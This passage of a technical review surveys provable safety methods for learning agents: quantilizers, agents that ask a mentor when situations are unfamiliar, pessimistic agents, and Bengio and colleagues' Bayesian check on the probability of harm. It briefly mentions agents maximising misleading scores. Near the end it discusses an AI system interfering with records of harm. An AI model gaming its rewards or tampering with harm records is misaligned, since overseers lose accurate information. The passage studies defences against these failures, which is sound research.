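The argument for assuming that k is small is that, as *When to use quantilization* puts it, people may forget to mention a possible failure but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. That seems reasonable for mistakes they know about. If the brokers wrongly believe that a kind of trade is safe, they will underestimate the harm they do, and the factor of 1/q still applies to the actual harm.

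Carey tested quantilizers on three simple video games with misleading scores, using between 380 and 3,835 human demonstrations. In all three games, the quantilizers beat agents that maximised the misleading score. The most selective quantilizer did much better than plain imitation in one game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including the only game where the theory gave a guarantee. The quantilizers had to learn from a limited sample of human play, and the theorem doesn't account for errors in that learning.

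*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the same idea to an agent that sees false rewards in some states. The agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. If 100 states pass the threshold and five of them are really worthless, the agent ends up in a worthless one 5 per cent of the time. An agent that picks the state with the highest observed reward may end up in a worthless one every time.

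### Asking a mentor when a situation is unfamiliar

A robot that carries loads across mountains can't try every slope to learn which ones will avalanche. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, let it ask a mentor, in this case a mountain guide. In each of T rounds, the robot sees its situation, described by n numbers, and either acts or asks. If it asks, it does what the guide would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of these probabilities for the actions taken is the chance of getting through all T rounds. The robot never sees the probabilities. Its regret is the guide's chance of getting through all T rounds minus its own.

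The robot needs a way to apply one answer to other situations. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, which means that if the robot is in situation x but takes the guide's action for situation x′, its probability of avoiding catastrophe differs from what her action for x would give by at most L times the distance between x and x′. For example, her action for a 30-degree slope must be nearly as safe on a 30.1-degree slope as the action she would choose there. If snow suddenly gives way between those two angles, the slopes must be described so that they are far apart.

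Even with this assumption, no method that asks in a vanishing share of rounds works for every guide. Plaut and colleagues prove this by dividing the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own right action, so that an answer about one section doesn't help in the others. With L = 1, a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, the robot has to guess in at least 90 per cent of sections. It makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, and each adds about 1/40,000 to the risk on average. The robot's chance of getting through is therefore about 1 in 77,000, although the guide would certainly have got through.

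The robot can succeed if the guide's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn by ordinary methods. It then does two things:

1. It predicts what the guide would do, using a standard learning algorithm that it updates with her answers to occasional random questions.
2. Before following a prediction, it looks for an earlier situation, within a distance ε, in which it asked and the guide took the predicted action. If there is none, it asks.

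The first step limits the number of wrong predictions, and the second limits the harm from each to Lε. With L = 1 and ε = 0.001, twenty wrong predictions add at most about 0.02 to the chance of catastrophe. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, this one doesn't decide whether to ask by estimating what the person wants.

Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the regret is at most T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is at most T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). As the number of rounds T grows, both the total added risk and the share of rounds with a question approach zero.

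### When the robot must also do something useful

A robot can avoid catastrophe without ever delivering anything. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to rewards in a world where actions can have permanent effects. It compares the robot with a guide who starts from the same place and makes her own journey. This is a stricter test than comparing the robot with a guide who takes over wherever it has ended up, since a guide who took over at the bottom of a crevasse might do no better than the robot.

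The proof has three steps. The first turns a learner that sees the right answer every time into one that sees it only when it asks. The second adds the rule about unfamiliar situations. The third shows that the resulting protection against catastrophe also ensures a high reward.

The third step works because the robot never sees the probabilities of catastrophe, so its guarantee holds for any probabilities that satisfy local generalization. We can therefore define "catastrophe" as ending up anywhere the guide would be less likely to go than the robot. Protection against every such catastrophe keeps the robot's situation close to the guide's. If the two differ with probability at most r in each round, the robot loses at most about rT in total from being in worse places. It loses little from taking worse actions in the same places because it makes few mistakes.

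The robot never observes rewards, so the bound holds for every reward function with values between 0 and 1. It is therefore more general than the guarantees for a known set of preferences. But the bound compares the robot only with the guide, who may perform far below the best possible for a given reward function.

Both the total reward lost and the number of questions are at most T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again apart from constants and logarithms. With those set to 1, the two papers' bounds for a million rounds are:

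| | One number describes the situation | Ten numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions (2024) | 100,000 | 720,000 |
| Added chance of catastrophe (2024) | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Questions (2025) | 32,000 | 530,000 |
| Average reward lost per round (2025) | 0.03 | 0.53 |

With n = 10, the 2025 bound falls to one question per hundred rounds only after 10⁴⁴ rounds. The robot has to cover the whole space of situations with questions, and that space grows exponentially with n. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use and suggest that starting with recorded examples could considerably reduce the number of questions. The robot must also see everything the guide's choice depends on and measure distances between situations perfectly, which amounts to knowing exactly when a situation is too unfamiliar to handle alone.

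If the guide has false beliefs, the guarantee still applies but may be of little use. A guide who wrongly thinks that snow bridges always hold will lead the robot onto them, and when it falls it will still have no regret in the theorem's sense. Even rare mistakes add up. If each of her decisions has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being fatal, she survives 1,000 rounds only 37 per cent of the time, and a robot that matches her does no better. If her beliefs change, so that she acts differently in the same situation, she no longer has the fixed policy that the theorem assumes.

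### Doing better than the mentor

An advisor can be useful without being very good. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) requires only that the advisor never takes an action that permanently reduces what is achievable (a trap), and that she takes the best long-term action with at least some small probability ε. For example, a guide who takes the best path one time in ten and otherwise takes safe ones would qualify. Always asking her would give mediocre results, but Kosoy's agent eventually does nearly as well as the best possible policy.

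The agent starts with N hypotheses about how the world works and how the advisor behaves. It picks one at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a while. Before each step, it checks whether the advisor might take the same step under every remaining hypothesis, and asks her if the check fails. A step that passes can't lead into a trap, because the advisor never enters one.

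With discount factor γ, the regret as a share of the highest possible return shrinks like (1 − γ)^(1/4) as γ approaches 1, and the number of questions grows only like (1 − γ)^(−1/4). But the constants are large, and the regret bound grows like N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, ten actions, ε = 0.1, the other constants set to 1 and non-fatal errors that lose little return, the regret bound falls to 0.1 only if the agent plans about 2 × 10¹⁸ steps ahead. The theorem also requires finitely many states and one of the N hypotheses to be true.

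Kosoy's agent knows the reward function, so the theorem does not by itself help someone whose preferences the agent has wrong. The check still limits the damage, because the agent takes only actions that the advisor might take, as long as it has not ruled out the true hypothesis. For the same reason, one false belief held by the advisor can be fatal. If the guide sometimes crosses snow bridges because she wrongly thinks they are safe, the agent will count crossing them as safe too. A false belief that makes her avoid a safe path does no harm unless that path is the best one.

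### Respecting precedent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proposes an agent that guards against disasters nobody has thought to describe. The agent assigns probabilities to a possibly infinite list of models of the world and selects the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches β. It then applies maximin to these models, instead of to preferences, by choosing the plan whose worst case across them is best.

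The agent also has a range of models of its mentor. At each step it draws one model of the mentor and one of the world, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It lets the mentor act if this estimate exceeds the worst-case value of its own plan by more than a random margin, or if every plan of its own has a worst-case value of zero. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it lets the mentor act approaches zero. It can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between options worth 1 and ½, the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time.

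The safety result concerns any event that has never happened and that a sufficiently simple program can recognise. Take a model that matches the real world until someone steps onto a snow bridge, and then predicts a reward of zero forever. Until someone does, no observation can count against this model relative to the true one. If β is high enough, the model stays among those the agent considers, and every plan that begins with a step onto a snow bridge has a worst-case value of zero. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most

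(1 − β)/(c·w)

where w is the prior probability of the true model, and c is the prior probability of the gloomy model divided by w. With w = 0.01 and c = 0.001, keeping this probability below 1 per cent requires β to be at least 0.9999999. An agent that pessimistic may ask for help for a very long time, and Cohen and Hutter have no bound on how long. Their agent is also computationally intractable unless its set of models is very simple.

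The safety result holds even if the rewards don't reflect what the person wants, although the agent's performance is measured by them. But it depends on the mentor not setting a bad precedent. If the guide steps onto a snow bridge once because she thinks it is safe, the result no longer rules out the agent doing the same. Her other false beliefs don't weaken the guarantee unless she acts on them.

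### Bounding the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a separate check that blocks an action if the probability of harm might be too high. They compare it to a committee whose members have different theories of the world, one of which is correct. A majority vote could miss the danger, but the highest estimate of harm from any member can't be lower than the estimate from the member with the correct theory. However, some member may always predict disaster, so the check has to ignore theories that have become too implausible.

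If the true theory has prior probability p, the chance that Bayes' rule ever reduces the theory's probability below δp is at most δ, because the inverse of that probability does not rise on average as data come in and so can't often grow by a factor of 1/δ. Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by their current probability and keep each one that has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and those above it. If α is below δp, the true theory is always among those kept, with probability at least 1 − δ. The highest probability of harm estimated by any kept theory is then an upper bound on the true probability of harm.

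Suppose there were ten equally likely theories, and the data have ruled out all but three:

| Theory | Current probability | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.5 |

Here p = 0.1. For a guarantee that holds with probability 95 per cent, α must be below 0.005, so the check keeps all three theories and its bound is 0.5. With α = 0.02, the check drops theory C and the bound falls to 0.02, but it is guaranteed with a probability of less than 80 per cent. Averaging over the theories gives 0.008, but this is not a valid bound if C is true.

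The prior therefore has to include the true theory, and the designer needs to know roughly how much probability the prior gives it. With a million equally likely theories instead of ten, α would have to be below 0.00000005, and a theory that predicts disaster could remain under consideration despite much contrary evidence. If the true theory is missing, the belief may converge to the closest wrong one, as in Berk's theorem, and the bound may be too low. Bengio and colleagues also prove a version that doesn't require α, but it applies only after an unspecified amount of independent data.

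They tested the check in a game with ten options, where a reward above a certain level causes an explosion that ends the game. With α close to 0, the check blocked nearly everything, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked little and explosions were common. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a check that simply averages over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. This small test therefore gives little reason to prefer the cautious bound in practice, though it does confirm that caution can greatly reduce reward.

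The game also showed that limiting the risk of each action can still leave the total risk high. A check that used the true probabilities and allowed any action with a risk of up to 10 per cent still led to many explosions. Over 25 actions, that limit permits a total risk of up to 93 per cent. Keeping the total below 1 per cent would require a limit of 0.04 per cent per action.

### Harm that nobody reports

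The check needs reliable information about harm, though it doesn't need a model of how the person chooses. Suppose a reviewer labels code as harmful or harmless and misses some security holes. One theory is that any code with a hole is harmful, and another is that only code with holes she would notice is harmful. The two theories fit her labels equally well until she misses a hole. Suppose the probability that she labels code with such a hole "harmless" is 1 per cent under the first theory and 99 per cent under the second. If the two theories start out equally likely, two missed holes reduce the probability of the first to about 0.0001. With α = 0.004, the check then drops the first theory, even though it is correct.

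Bengio and colleagues consider a related case, where an AI system interferes with the records of harm. They suggest that if the correct theory counts such interference as harmful, a cautious system could avoid interfering from the start, before any false record has made that theory less plausible. This caution doesn't help with the reviewer, whose labels were wrong before the system did anything.
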